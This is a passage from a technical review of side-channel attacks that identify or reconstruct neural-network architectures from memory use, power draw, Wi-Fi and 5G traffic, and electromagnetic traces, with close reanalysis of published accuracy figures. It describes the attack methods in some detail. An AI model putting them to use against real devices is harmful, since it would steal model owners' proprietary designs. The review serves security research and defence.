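|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG-11, -19 | VGG-13, -16 |
| ResNet | ResNet-18, -50, -152 | ResNet-34, -101 |
| DenseNet | DenseNet-121, -201 | DenseNet-161, -169 |
| SqueezeNet | SqueezeNet 1.0 | SqueezeNet 1.1 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
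| Inception, MobileNet, AlexNet | One model each | None |

Each new VGG and ResNet is between two training variants in depth, so the classifier only has to interpolate between training examples to recognise it. A ResNet deeper than ResNet-152 would have been a harder test.

The test on new variants used 100 traces for each of the five families, recorded on a Jetson Nano, the smallest board in the study. The classifier could assign any of its eight labels, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With memory use, processor load and GPU load combined, the classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time on known variants and 87.2 per cent on new ones.

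The three measurements differed in how well they worked on new variants. On known variants, each gave good accuracy on its own: 98.3 per cent for memory, 94.2 for GPU load and 89.2 for processor load. On new variants, every combination that included memory stayed between about 87 and 90 per cent, and accuracy dropped sharply without it. GPU load alone gave the worst result. Patwari and colleagues point out that processor and GPU loads depend on scheduling and other conditions that change between runs, while a program needs roughly the same memory every time. That explains why memory is more reliable on known models. It doesn't fully explain why GPU load did so badly on new variants, since its 94.2 per cent accuracy shows that it was reliable enough on known ones. Presumably GPU load helped the classifier recognise particular models, while memory use reflected more of what the members of a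 family share.

The best result on new variants on the Nano was 89.8 per cent, using memory and processor load without GPU load. An attacker could not have known in advance to leave out GPU load. When the researchers repeated the experiment on another Jetson board, the best pair was memory and GPU load, at 86.6 per cent, while memory and processor load reached only 77.4 per cent. The 87.2 per cent for all three measurements is therefore the fairer summary of the Nano experiment. With all three, the classifiers the researchers trained for the two other boards reached 79.8 and 95.6 per cent on new variants.

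A further repeat in TensorFlow reached 94.0 per cent, but this is weak evidence. Only four of the families were available, and the test on new variants used only two networks. One of them, DenseNet-201, is also listed as a training model, so unless that is a misprint, half of the test was closed-world.

The victim program in these experiments loaded its images and weights before running the network, and the classifier used eight seconds from a recording of the whole run. Nazari and colleagues recorded only after the model was in memory, which they regard as more realistic. It is unclear how much of the family pattern in the memory curves comes from loading. If much of it does, an attacker who starts recording on a device that has been running for hours would miss that part.

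### New designs and new weights

Nazari and colleagues trained on 20 models from eight families and tested on 11 others. Each example in their data consists of six series of 20,000 timings, one series for each loop the attacker runs beside the victim. They tried two kinds of attacker. One has full control of the system and can lower the processor's power limit. The other is an ordinary user who must give the processor extra work to exceed the default limit.

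| Processor | Attacker | Exact model, known (%) | Family, known models (%) | Family, new models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon W-2135 | Full control | 99 | 100 | 92 |
| Intel Xeon W-2135 | Ordinary user | 90 | 93 | 86 |
| Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | Full control | 95 | 99 | 91 |
| Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 | Ordinary user | 84 | 91 | 84 |
| AMD EPYC 7302 with Nvidia GPU | Full control | 88 | 90 | 89 |
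| AMD EPYC 7302 with Nvidia GPU | Ordinary user | 77 | 83 | 81 |

The classifiers scored seven or eight percentage points lower on new models than on known ones on the Intel processors, but only one or two points lower on the AMD machine. On new models, they scored six to eight points lower when the attacker lacked full control, so on these machines the attacker's privileges mattered at least as much as whether the model was new.

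In discussing their results, Nazari and colleagues give averages of over 98 per cent for known models and 89.5 per cent for new ones, which do not match the paper's table. Their conclusion gives 96.3 and 90.6 per cent, which are the averages for an attacker with full control of the machine. For an ordinary user, the averages are 89 and about 84 per cent. The ordinary-user figures are arguably more relevant, because someone with full control can often read the model out of the machine's memory and does not need a side channel.

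The paper's "unknown model families" were all in the training data, and the lists of models show how close the test models are to the training models. The accuracies in the last column are for the AMD machine and an attacker with full control, the only case for which the paper reports accuracy by family.

| Family | Test models | Closest training models | Main difference | Correct family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
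| ViT | ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | Patch size | 90 |
| ResNet | ResNet-18, -34, -50 | ResNet-50, -101, -152 | Depth for two; weights for ResNet-50 | 88 |
| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-Large | ConvNeXt-Large | Weights | 79 |
| MobileNet | MobileNetV1, 0.75 width | MobileNetV1, full width | Width and image size | 91 |
| Inception | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Shortcut connections and depth | 84 |
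| VGG | VGG-16 | VGG-13, -19 | Depth | 97 |
| MiT | MiT-B1 | MiT-B0, -B2 | Size | 100 |
| BERT | DistilBERT, BERT-Base | DistilBERT, BERT-Base | Weights and final layer | 87 |

Four of the eleven test models (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Large, DistilBERT and BERT-Base) have essentially the same design as a training model. On the AMD machine, this overlap seems to have lowered the results, although one would expect it to raise them. The five families whose test model had a new design averaged 92 per cent, while the three ConvNeXt and BERT models, which had familiar designs but new weights, averaged 84 per cent. This comparison leaves out the ResNet figure, which mixes both kinds. The worst result of all was for ConvNeXt-Large, which was in the training set with other weights.

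If a classifier makes more errors on familiar designs than on new ones, novelty can't be the main source of its errors. The number of training models per family may matter more. ConvNeXt had one, BERT and Inception had two each, and the others apart from MiT had three or four. The classifier generally did better on families with more training models, except for MiT, but eight families are too few to establish a pattern.

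The closed-world results suggest another cause. Two of the 20 training models are Inception-v3 networks that differ in their weights. A classifier that used only the design would have to guess between them and would get about half of their traces wrong, which would limit its accuracy over all 20 models to about 95 per cent. The classifier reached 99 per cent on the first Intel processor, so it must have used something else to tell the two apart, perhaps an effect of the weights on power draw, the way each model prepares its images, or conditions that changed between recording sessions. Such cues improve accuracy on fresh traces of a known model but are useless or misleading when the same design has new weights, which would fit the poor results for ConvNeXt and BERT.

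The typical victim is a published network that a developer has retrained, so the relevant figure is accuracy on familiar designs with new weights. Closed-world accuracy overstates this figure if part of it comes from recognising particular copies of a model.

### Which families the classifiers mix up

In the experiments of Patwari and colleagues, most of the errors on new variants involved DenseNet. With memory use alone, the classifier mistook many DenseNets for AlexNet or Inception. Adding processor load improved the results, and most of the DenseNets it still got wrong were classified as Inception. DenseNet and Inception are the two families whose memory curves look alike on the Nano. This may be because both join the outputs of several layers into larger blocks of data, but nobody has tested this. One of the two new DenseNets, DenseNet-161, also has wider layers than either DenseNet in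 the training set, so it is not really a network of intermediate size.

The classifier did much worse on DenseNets than its average accuracy of 89.8 per cent suggests. That average means 51 errors in 500 traces, of which only 100 were DenseNets. If nearly all the errors were on DenseNets, the classifier misidentified about half of them and identified the other four families almost perfectly. However, it seldom labelled another network a DenseNet. An attacker can therefore rely more on the label "DenseNet" than on the label "Inception", which the classifier may well have given to a DenseNet.

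The confusion depends on the device. On the second Jetson board, where DenseNet and ResNet have similar memory curves, a classifier using memory alone misclassified DenseNets as ResNets. GPU load helped separate the two. This suggests that the errors come at least as much from chance similarities between curves on a particular board as from similarities between the network designs.

Classifiers can also confuse networks of similar size. When Patwari and colleagues cut the traces from eight seconds to 1.5, the classifier began to mix up known variants of MobileNet, SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet, all small networks. It also misidentified most of the ResNets as DenseNets, which they attribute to the shortcut connections that both use. AlexNet, Inception and VGG, which they describe as larger, remained easy to identify. A short trace apparently shows whether a network is large or small and something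 about its general type, but the classifier needs a longer trace to pick up finer differences.

Nazari and colleagues found that their classifier's errors on new models were mainly between ViT and BERT. They consider this unsurprising because both are transformers. ViT works on images and BERT on text, so the classifier was evidently responding to more than the type of input.

But MiT is also a transformer, and the classifier identified it every time. MiT was the only family that performed image segmentation, in which a network labels every part of an image instead of the image as a whole, so the classifier may have recognised the task rather than the family. To rule this out, the researchers would have to add a second segmentation family or run MiT on the same task as ViT. MiT-B1 also lies between the two sizes used in training, which probably made it easier to identify.

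The errors reflect at least three kinds of resemblance between networks: similar curves on one device, similar size, and similar operations. Only similar operations would reveal something about the victim's design, and an attacker cannot tell from a wrong label alone which kind of resemblance produced it.

### How many variants the figures rest on

The number of traces in these studies makes the results look more precise than they are. Patwari and colleagues tested 500 traces of new variants, but these came from only eight networks. Traces of the same network resemble each other, so a classifier that misjudges one tends to misjudge most of the others. SqueezeNet 1.1 supplied a fifth of the traces, so accuracy could not have exceeded 80 per cent if the classifier had failed on all of them. Results also differed widely between the three Jetson boards on the same eight networks, which suggests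 that a different selection of variants could have moved the result by several points in either direction.

The 11 models tested by Nazari and colleagues include seven new designs, and Arefin and Serwadda's list includes 25. This brings the three studies' total to 40 tests of new variants, though some tests used the same network. Only two of the 40 tests used transformers (ViT and MiT-B1), and the rest used convolutional image networks. The studies now mainly show how the attack worked on an earlier generation of models, and they offer very little evidence about new variants of the transformers that many developers now use.

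The number of training models per family probably explains part of the gap between the 42 per cent of Arefin and Serwadda and the 80 to 96 per cent of the other two studies. But Patwari and colleagues trained on only one SqueezeNet and one ShuffleNet, and their classifier had less trouble with new variants of these families than with those of DenseNet, for which it had two training models. The studies also differ in channel and in the amount of data behind each classification. Arefin and Serwadda classified the power readings for one image at a time, while the others used eight seconds of activity or 20,000 timings per loop. A clean comparison would keep the channel and the families fixed, vary only the number of training variants, and test separately on variants inside and outside the range of training sizes.

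Whether a test model counts as a new variant or a new family can depend on how researchers classify hybrids. Nazari and colleagues count the hybrid Inception-ResNet as an Inception network, and their classifier labelled it Inception in 84 per cent of cases. Had they treated it as a separate family, those answers would all have been wrong, and the 84 per cent would instead measure how consistently the classifier assigns an unfamiliar family to one of its relatives.

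## Experiments with families absent from training

In the experiments described so far, the training data included relatives of every victim, so the classifier always had a correct family label to choose. Two studies, both on federated learning and from the same group at George Mason University, include traces for which the right answer is "none of these". Neither study names a held-out family, so no published experiment appears to meet the full definition of a held-out-family test.

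In each round of federated learning, a device downloads the shared model, trains it on local data and uploads an update. The size of the update (about four bytes per parameter) and how long the device pauses before uploading it both depend on the model.

*FLARE* uses two very broad families, convolutional and recurrent networks, and *FLINT* adds transformers as a third. Even a convolutional network with an entirely new backbone (its main stack of layers) would therefore count as a new variant of a known family. To hold out a whole family, researchers would have to remove every transformer, for example, from the training data.

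Broad families may also make it harder to reject networks from families absent from training. The convolutional class in *FLARE* ranges from custom networks to standard ones such as ResNet-18, whose updates take about 47 megabytes. A network from an outside family could easily have updates in the same size range as that class.

### FLARE: convolutional and recurrent networks over Wi-Fi

For *FLARE*, Shuvo and colleagues recorded the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic between a desktop server and three different client machines. The convolutional networks in the study included ResNet-18, MobileNetV2, DenseNet and custom designs. The recurrent networks were a plain recurrent network, three standard designs with more elaborate memory (LSTM, bidirectional LSTM and GRU) and a hybrid of LSTM and GRU.

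The researchers trained the convolutional networks on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the recurrent networks on motion-sensor readings, sunspot records and electrocardiograms. They also varied how the server combined the updates.

They computed two sets of features for each window of traffic. Flow-level features, such as packets per second and the spread of packet sizes in each direction, summarise the whole window. Packet-level features are a histogram of packet sizes, plus the size and timing of the first and last packets. For each family, one random forest used the flow-level features and another used the packet-level features. A second-stage classifier combined their probabilities into a yes or no. The table gives the results with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, as the second stage.

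| Family to detect | Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Closed world | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Convolutional | Open world | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| Recurrent | Closed world | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.980 |
| Recurrent | Open world | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.880 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the family's traces that get a "yes". The paper's abstract reports an F1 score of over 98 per cent in the closed world and up to 91 per cent in the open world. The open-world figure is for convolutional networks, and recurrent networks scored 88 per cent.

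The paper recommends combining the two sets of features, but the flow-level features alone did slightly better in the open-world tests. They scored 0.929 for convolutional networks and 0.917 for recurrent networks when the second stage was XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees. The scores varied more between test rounds than between feature sets, so this ranking may not mean much.

None of these figures is an unknown recall. Precision falls when the classifier accepts unknown traces, but the size of the fall depends on how many unknown traces the test contains. With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.85, the classifier wrongly accepted about 18 traces for every 100 convolutional ones. That is 18 per cent of the other traces if the test had 100 of them per 100 convolutional ones, and 88 per cent if it had 20. Shuvo and colleagues do not report how many other traces there were.

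### What FLARE's unknown class contained

*FLARE* describes the added models only as "previously unseen architectures", without naming or counting them. Under its threat model, the attacker should label traffic from "other model types" as unknown, which suggests families other than convolutional and recurrent networks. The paper mentions transformers and MLP-Mixers (image networks with neither convolution nor attention) only as architectures for future work to identify.

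Each classifier separates one family from "Rest", but the paper also doesn't say what training data Rest contained. It mentions no rejection threshold, so any examples of unknown traffic that influenced the classifiers must have been in Rest.

The results offer some indirect evidence that Rest contained a third kind of traffic as well as the other family. If it had contained only the other family, the two classifiers would have been solving the same problem with the labels swapped, and a trace rejected by one would nearly always have been accepted by the other. But the flow-level version with XGBoost missed about one in eight traces of each family and never assigned a trace to the wrong family. Both classifiers therefore probably rejected the same traces, which is easier to explain if they were also trained to reject a third kind of traffic. This could have been ordinary network traffic,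 since the researchers chose the design partly to recognise traffic unrelated to federated learning. The evidence is weak, though, because the test seems to have been very small.

We can estimate the test's size from the published averages and standard deviations. For the version in the table, the smallest test that gives exactly the open-world figures has five rounds, each with three convolutional and three recurrent traces. The classifiers would have made no errors in two rounds. In each of the other three, they would have wrongly accepted one trace as convolutional and missed one recurrent trace. Larger tests with the same proportions would also fit, but the spread of the other results suggests that the test was small. For example, the flow-level version with logistic regression had an average recall of 0.733 on convolutional networks, with a standard deviation of 0.327.

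Shuvo and colleagues attribute the lower precision to unseen models whose traffic resembles that of convolutional networks. That may be right, but in this reconstruction the number of traces wrongly accepted as convolutional equals the number of recurrent traces missed, so they could be the same traces. The paper's plots show some recurrent traces close to the convolutional ones, which the researchers attribute to similar packet timing. If the missed recurrent traces were the ones accepted as convolutional, the errors were confusions between two known families, and the unknown architectures may have caused none of them. A table of true and predicted labels for the open-world test would show whether this happened.

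Unknown families also do not easily explain the drop in recall for recurrent networks, from 0.962 to 0.800, because adding unknown traces to a test cannot change how many recurrent traces a fixed classifier finds. The researchers either trained the open-world classifier differently or tested it on different recurrent traces. If some of those traces came from recurrent designs absent from training, the experiment partly tested held-out variants of a known family.

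### A trained "others" class and a new family

It matters whether Rest contained a third kind of traffic, because a classifier can learn to recognise "others" like any other class. Suppose an attacker trains a classifier on three classes: convolutional networks, recurrent networks, and web browsing and video calls labelled "others". If the test also uses browsing and video calls, every kind of traffic in it was represented in training. The test is then closed-world with three classes, even though one is called "others".

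Suppose a device starts to train a transformer. Its traffic has the download, pause and upload pattern of federated learning, which web browsing lacks. The transformer resembles the two known families on the features that separate browsing from training, so the classifier will probably assign it to one of them. Good results on background traffic are therefore weak evidence of how the classifier handles unknown neural networks. They still have some practical value, because an eavesdropper must first find the devices that are training a model.

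If the attacker added transformers to the "others" class, the classifier might reject transformers very well, but only because it was trained on them. MLP-Mixers would still be absent from its training data. A varied "others" class may help the classifier reject families absent from training, but researchers can measure this only by testing on a family that is in neither the known classes nor the "others" class.

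Shuvo and colleagues argue that an attacker can add a family to *FLARE* by training one more yes-or-no classifier, without retraining the whole system. But if the new family is transformers and the existing convolutional classifier had none in its Rest class, that classifier may label them convolutional, leaving the attacker with two positive results for one trace. This could well happen, because the classifier in *FLINT* confused convolutional networks with transformers more than any other pair. Retraining the old classifiers with transformers in Rest would be safer.

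### FLINT: three families over 5G

*FLINT* uses scheduling messages from a 5G base station instead of Wi-Fi packets. These unencrypted messages specify when each device may send or receive data, and how much. Shuvo and colleagues built a small 5G network with three client devices and recorded the messages with a radio receiver. They divided the recordings into 300-second windows, long enough to contain several rounds of training.

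The classifier looks at each window in three ways:

- how much of the variation in activity comes from fast and slow changes;
- how regular the rounds of training are in timing and size;
- how activity develops from one round to the next, using a small recurrent network.

Each method gives a probability for each of the three families, and a logistic regression combines the nine probabilities. In the closed world, the average F1 score over the families (the macro F1) was 0.930. Recurrent networks were the easiest to identify, at 0.978, followed by transformers at 0.918 and convolutional networks at 0.895. The researchers also adapted the summary statistics of *FLARE* to the 5G records. This gave a lower score, 0.834, so the timing of the rounds evidently adds useful information.

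The 0.930 figure may be somewhat too high, even for a closed-world test. Shuvo and colleagues treated each window as an independent observation and split the windows at random within each family. They do not mention keeping windows from one training session together, so a test window may have come from the same session as a training window.

### The rejection test in FLINT

For the open-world test, Shuvo and colleagues trained the classifier on the three families only. It rejected a window as "Others" if its confidence was below a threshold, which they had set to keep about 90 per cent of validation windows from the known families. Examples of "Others" therefore played no part in training or in the choice of threshold, which makes this a cleaner design than the one in *FLARE*. The published table has a single row:

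| Method | Unknown recall | False acceptance rate | Macro F1 on known families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.909 |

The classifier rejected about one in nine unknown windows and assigned the rest to a known family. The threshold also rejects about 10 per cent of windows from known families. Rejecting 10 per cent of all windows at random would give an unknown recall of 0.10, only about one percentage point lower than the classifier's. At this threshold, the classifier's confidence therefore carried almost no information about whether a window was unknown. The paper does not give the number of unknown windows, so the one-point difference may be due to chance.

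Shuvo and colleagues conclude that the classifier remains overconfident on traffic from families it was not trained on, and that a confidence threshold is not enough to detect this traffic. They call for specialised open-set methods, which would include OpenMax and its successors, but they do not test any of these methods or any other thresholds. A stricter threshold would reject more unknown windows, but it would probably also reject many more known ones.

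According to the paper, the F1 score of 0.909 covers only the known windows that the classifier accepted. Removing the least confident answers should normally raise accuracy, but this score is lower than the 0.930 without rejection. The researchers may have split the data differently or counted rejected windows as errors. Either way, the score is almost the same as the 0.914 that *FLARE* reports for convolutional networks in the open world. A classifier can therefore score above 0.9 on known families while accepting nearly nine in ten unknown traces, so the 91 per cent in *FLARE* is not evidence that it recognises unknown architectures.

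### What counted as "Others"

The "Others" in *FLINT* were a mixture of unseen model variants and background traffic unrelated to federated learning. The paper doesn't name the variants, give the proportions of the mixture, or report results for the two components separately.

If an unseen variant was, say, a new kind of ResNet, then "convolutional" was the correct family. That answer counts as a false acceptance in this test, although it would count as a success in the previous section's experiments with new variants. Some of the 88.9 per cent may therefore be correct answers.

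The split could change the interpretation considerably. Suppose half of the unknown windows came from new variants of known families and the classifier correctly accepted all of them. It would then have to reject about 22 per cent of the background windows to reach an overall unknown recall of 11.1 per cent. That is still poor, but it is twice the rate expected by chance. If the unseen variants belonged to families outside the three, the published figure needs no adjustment.

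Background traffic should be the easier part of the test, since web browsing and video calls have no regular cycle of training rounds. Surprisingly, the classifier didn't reject more of it. One possible reason is a preprocessing step that repairs gaps in the recordings.

The receiver misses some of the base station's announcements, so Shuvo and colleagues fill in what they assume is missing. Their procedure inserts an outgoing burst wherever an incoming burst has none before it, and inserts whole rounds wherever the gap between two incoming bursts is much longer than usual. For a device that is training a model, this restores a real pattern, and without it the macro F1 falls from 0.930 to 0.862. For a device that is streaming video, the same procedure would insert training rounds that never happened and make the traffic look more like federated learning. The paper describes applying the procedure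 to every device's trace. Nobody has reported how well the classifier rejects background traffic without this step, which would be simple to test on the existing recordings.

The classifier's design probably contributes too, because the final stage receives only the family probabilities from the three methods, which do not show how well a trace fits any family. An open-set method for *FLINT* would probably have to use the underlying features, such as the timing and size of the rounds.

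The threshold does respond to some changes in traffic. In a test of a defence, Shuvo and colleagues padded the updates of convolutional networks to 5 megabytes. The classifier then rejected a third of the windows as unknown and assigned the others to the wrong family. It rejected this disguised traffic from a known family three times as often as traffic from families absent from training. An attacker therefore can't conclude from an "unknown" result from such a classifier that the victim uses a new kind of network.

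### How many held-out-family tests exist

*FLARE* and *FLINT* appear to be the only published studies that test an architecture classifier on unknown classes through a side channel. Neither reports a result for a named family with all its members removed from training, so no true held-out-family test was found. Relevant tests may have been missed, because one could easily be a single paragraph in a paper about something else. The table shows what other studies, on several channels, kept out of training.

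| Study | Known classes | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 13 networks in five families | Recordings |
| *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* | Convolutional and recurrent networks | Recordings |
| Patwari and colleagues | Eight families | Recordings; variants of five families |
| Nazari and colleagues | 20 models in eight families | Recordings; variants or weights in all eight families |
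| Shuvo and colleagues, *FLARE* | Two broad families | Unnamed "unseen" architectures |
| Shuvo and colleagues, *FLINT* | Three broad families | Unnamed variants and background traffic |

The 2025 federated-learning study is a forerunner of *FLARE* by two of the same researchers. The study's framework is meant to identify transformers as well, but its experiments include only convolutional and recurrent networks. They use 16 recordings for training and 23 for testing. One of the three classifiers identified all 23 correctly, and the other two had a reported accuracy of 95.7 per cent, which corresponds to one error each. Because the test included no unknown class, the perfect score does not show what the classifier would do with a transformer.

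Two larger datasets have the same limitation. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), participants identify 26 architectures from readings such as GPU load, memory use and temperature. Every recording has one of the 26 labels, and there is no "unknown" label. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identify language models from encrypted traffic and state that they assume a closed world. Their main experiments hold out prompts, so the classifier has to recognise a known model from its answers to new questions.

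Pouryousef and colleagues also increase the number of candidate models from five to 20, and accuracy falls from 98.5 to 92.2 per cent. The classifier has training traces for each added model, so this measures how well the attack handles a longer list of known candidates, not how well it handles new models. An attacker who trained the classifier on only the original five and met one of the other 15 would be wrong every time, unless the classifier could reject unknown models.

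Researchers in a neighbouring field use open-set methods on system measurements. *Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (2022) aims to recognise known patterns of memory use and detect those outside every known class. One of the earlier methods it describes replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, which is similar to the design of *FLARE*. Its workloads are not neural-network architectures, so its results do not add to the count, but they suggest that the gap is due more to a lack of attempts than to missing methods.

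Much of the data for a proper test already exists. Patwari and colleagues could leave out each of their eight families in turn without running another network, and Shuvo and colleagues could do the same with the three in *FLINT*. The closed-world errors in *FLINT* suggest that a classifier trained without transformers would label many of them convolutional. Recurrent networks have the most distinctive traffic, but a softmax threshold might still accept them.

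Leaving only two families in training would also narrow the range of useful confidence thresholds. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger one, which is the classifier's confidence, can never fall below 0.5. The datasets with eight or more families suit the test better, and using them would also show whether rejection fails for every new family or mainly for those that resemble a known one.

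## Reconstructing an architecture layer by layer

A classifier trained without DenseNet has no correct label for it, but most of the operations in a DenseNet also appear in other families. ResNet has the same convolutions, activations and pooling, and Inception also joins the outputs of several layers. An attacker who can recognise these operations in a trace and list them in order could describe a DenseNet, or another new family built from known operations, without having trained on examples of it.

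Layer-by-layer reconstruction can work with a short list of layer types. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, present a method, later named DeepSniffer, that covers seven. Most of the leading image networks of the time consisted of these seven types. Convolutional and fully connected layers do most of the arithmetic. Batch normalisation rescales values, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and pooling shrinks the image. Addition joins a shortcut to the main path, and concatenation puts several outputs side by side.

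### From a trace to a sequence of layers

The attacker first divides the trace into one piece per operation. A GPU finishes one operation before it starts the next, and its power draw drops sharply in between. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, detected these drops with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. Dividing the trace is harder when the software splits a layer into several GPU programs. Hu and colleagues report that a single convolution can run as more than ten programs, and a typical network as 65 to 1,500.

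The next step is to label each piece, for which Hu and colleagues used features such as how long each GPU program ran and how much data it read and wrote. When they looked at each program in isolation, they mislabelled about 30 per cent, partly because batch normalisation and ReLU leave similar traces.

They improved on this with a method from speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence can often help identify an unclear word. Their classifier similarly uses the whole series of programs as context to pick the most probable sequence of layers. They measured its error rate as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the true sequence's length. On networks with branches, using context reduced the error rate from 0.50 to 0.10.

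The order in which layers run does not show how they connect. Hu and colleagues worked out the connections from memory addresses, since data must have passed between two layers if one reads an address that the other wrote earlier. A magnetic sensor does not provide this information. Maia and colleagues demonstrated this by adding operations whose results the network never used. Their classifier labelled these operations correctly, but the reconstruction was still wrong because the signal did not show that the results were unused.

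### Estimating sizes and checking that they fit

A sequence of labels does not specify the size of each layer, but the amount of data a layer moves is a useful clue. Hu and colleagues found that a ReLU layer reads almost all its input over the memory bus, so the volume of traffic gives the input's size. The ReLU's neighbours must have matching sizes, so the attacker can work outwards from the ReLU to infer the sizes of other layers.

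Volume alone leaves several possibilities. A layer that outputs 200,704 numbers could have 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels or 256 channels of 28 × 28. The attacker can narrow these down with the rule that links a convolution's input width to its output width:

output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride⌋ + 1

Padding is the number of empty pixels added at each edge, stride is the step by which the filter moves, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the input is 56 pixels wide, a filter of width 3 with padding 1 gives an output width of 56 with stride 1 and 28 with stride 2. An attacker who knows that the stride is 1 can therefore discard the version with 256 channels.

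The same rule leaves other choices open. Filters of width 1, 3 and 5, with padding 0, 1 and 2 respectively, all turn a 56-pixel input into a 56-pixel output. Hu and colleagues assumed plausible filter widths and strides in their example and got several possible versions of ResNet-18, all from the same family.

Timing can help choose between filter widths. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) recorded the power draw of NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia design for a chip that runs neural networks, and found that larger filters took visibly longer. Their version of the chip runs at most eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters produces three bursts of activity, and the height of the last burst shows that it contains four filters.

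Maia and colleagues estimated each setting separately and then adjusted all of them together. Before this adjustment, their estimates for convolutional layers were right about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. The adjustment looks for whole numbers xᵢ that fit together and stay as close as possible to the first estimates xᵢ*, by minimising

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)².

This adjustment guarantees that the reconstructed network can run, but not that it matches the original. Suppose the attacker estimates that one layer outputs 58 channels and that the next takes in 64. If nothing else constrains these numbers, the adjustment sets both to 61, but the true value may well be 64.

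Dimension checks can also expose wrong labels. If the data shrinks to a quarter of its size between two convolutions, the layer in between could be pooling but not a ReLU, which leaves the size unchanged. The checks cannot detect when ReLU and batch normalisation are confused, because both preserve size. The two labelling errors in the ResNet-18 example, a missing batch normalisation and an extra ReLU, were of this kind.

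### New families made of known layers

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing on families absent from training. They generated 8,500 random networks, trained on 80 per cent of them, validated on the rest, and tested on well-known designs.

| Test network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 |
| Inception | 0.117 |
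| NASNet-Large | 0.132 |

The error rate on the random validation networks was about 0.08, higher than on any VGG or ResNet. A network's complexity therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it was unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues attribute the results for Inception and NASNet to those networks' greater depth and more complex connections.

This is much better evidence about new families than tests of family classifiers provide, but the families were not entirely new to the system. The random generator built networks from chains of layers, shortcuts with addition, and parallel branches with concatenation, which are the defining features of VGG, ResNet and Inception, respectively. The training data contained the building blocks of these families, though not the published networks. The layer types were also all known.

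The measurements were also cleaner than a real attacker's would be. Hu and colleagues emulated memory-bus probes with Nvidia's profiling software instead of attaching real ones, and the software records exactly when each GPU program starts and ends. When they added 30 per cent random noise to the data volumes, the validation error rate doubled to 0.16. They did not test noise in the start and end times, which might matter more.

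### New arrangements of familiar layers

Maia and colleagues trained on 500 networks, a mixture of random designs and variants of VGG and ResNet. Their main test used 64 networks, mostly new random ones, and they recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40. Both the arrangement and the sizes of the layers could be new in these tests. The results on ResNets provide little evidence about new families, because the training data also included ResNets.

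AlexNet was not among the published designs used for training, so reconstructing it is a small test of whether the method works on a new family. Maia and colleagues report how well the reconstructed AlexNet performed after retraining, but not how many of its layers were correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the reconstructions from four GPUs all scored about 85 per cent, while the original scored 82. Reconstructions of the other six networks scored within two percentage points of the originals. Given the larger gap for AlexNet, its reconstruction probably differed from the original, although it performed well.

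Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on 42 small networks, each with one convolution, one pooling layer and a final fully connected layer. They tested the classifiers on LeNet, an early network for recognising handwritten digits. The classifiers identified individual settings of LeNet's first convolution and pooling layers, such as filter size and stride, with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy.

None of the 42 training networks matched LeNet as a whole, but one probably contained these two layers. Gupta and colleagues used Caffe, whose standard version of LeNet starts with 20 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, followed by 2 × 2 pooling with a stride of 2. One of the training networks has exactly these layers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the attack would also work directly on AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, but they did not test this. Their filter-size classifier can only output 3, 5 or 7, while AlexNet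 starts with filters of width 11 and most of ResNet-50's convolutions have a width of 1.

In *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, Sharma (2025) developed SNATCH, an attack on a Xilinx accelerator that runs on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. *NNReArch* (2022) lists this accelerator among the most commonly used ways to run networks on FPGAs. The attacker records electromagnetic traces on a clone of the victim's device and learns to recognise individual layers instead of whole architectures. Sharma tested SNATCH on unseen architectures and on a second device, and proposed an error measure for the reconstruction. Sharma claims in the thesis abstract that the attack generalises but gives no accuracy figures there, so the abstract is only weak evidence of how well the method works.

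### Reference traces recorded during the attack

All these methods depend on a classifier trained before the attack. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds templates, or reference traces of candidate layers, during the attack. Its target is Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks on small devices. An attacker can record templates for the first layer, keep the best match, and use it as the starting point for the second. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91 per cent accuracy on unseen models.

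This approach does not need a fixed list of layer sizes, because the attacker can always record another candidate. The attacker still has to think of trying each layer type, but this restricts the attack less on a chip that supports a limited set of operations, since the attacker can try them all.

Reconstructing an architecture layer by layer is slow. Gupta and colleagues put the time at about three hours per layer, so a 50-layer network would take more than six days. A classifier trained in advance needs far more preparation but can label a new trace quickly.

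| Study | Channel | New at test time | Familiar at test time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Emulated memory-bus activity of a GPU | Whole published architectures and families | Layer types and general building blocks | Error rates of 0.017 to 0.132 |
| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field of a GPU's power cable | Arrangements and layer sizes | Layer types; ResNet family | 40 of 64 sequences exact |
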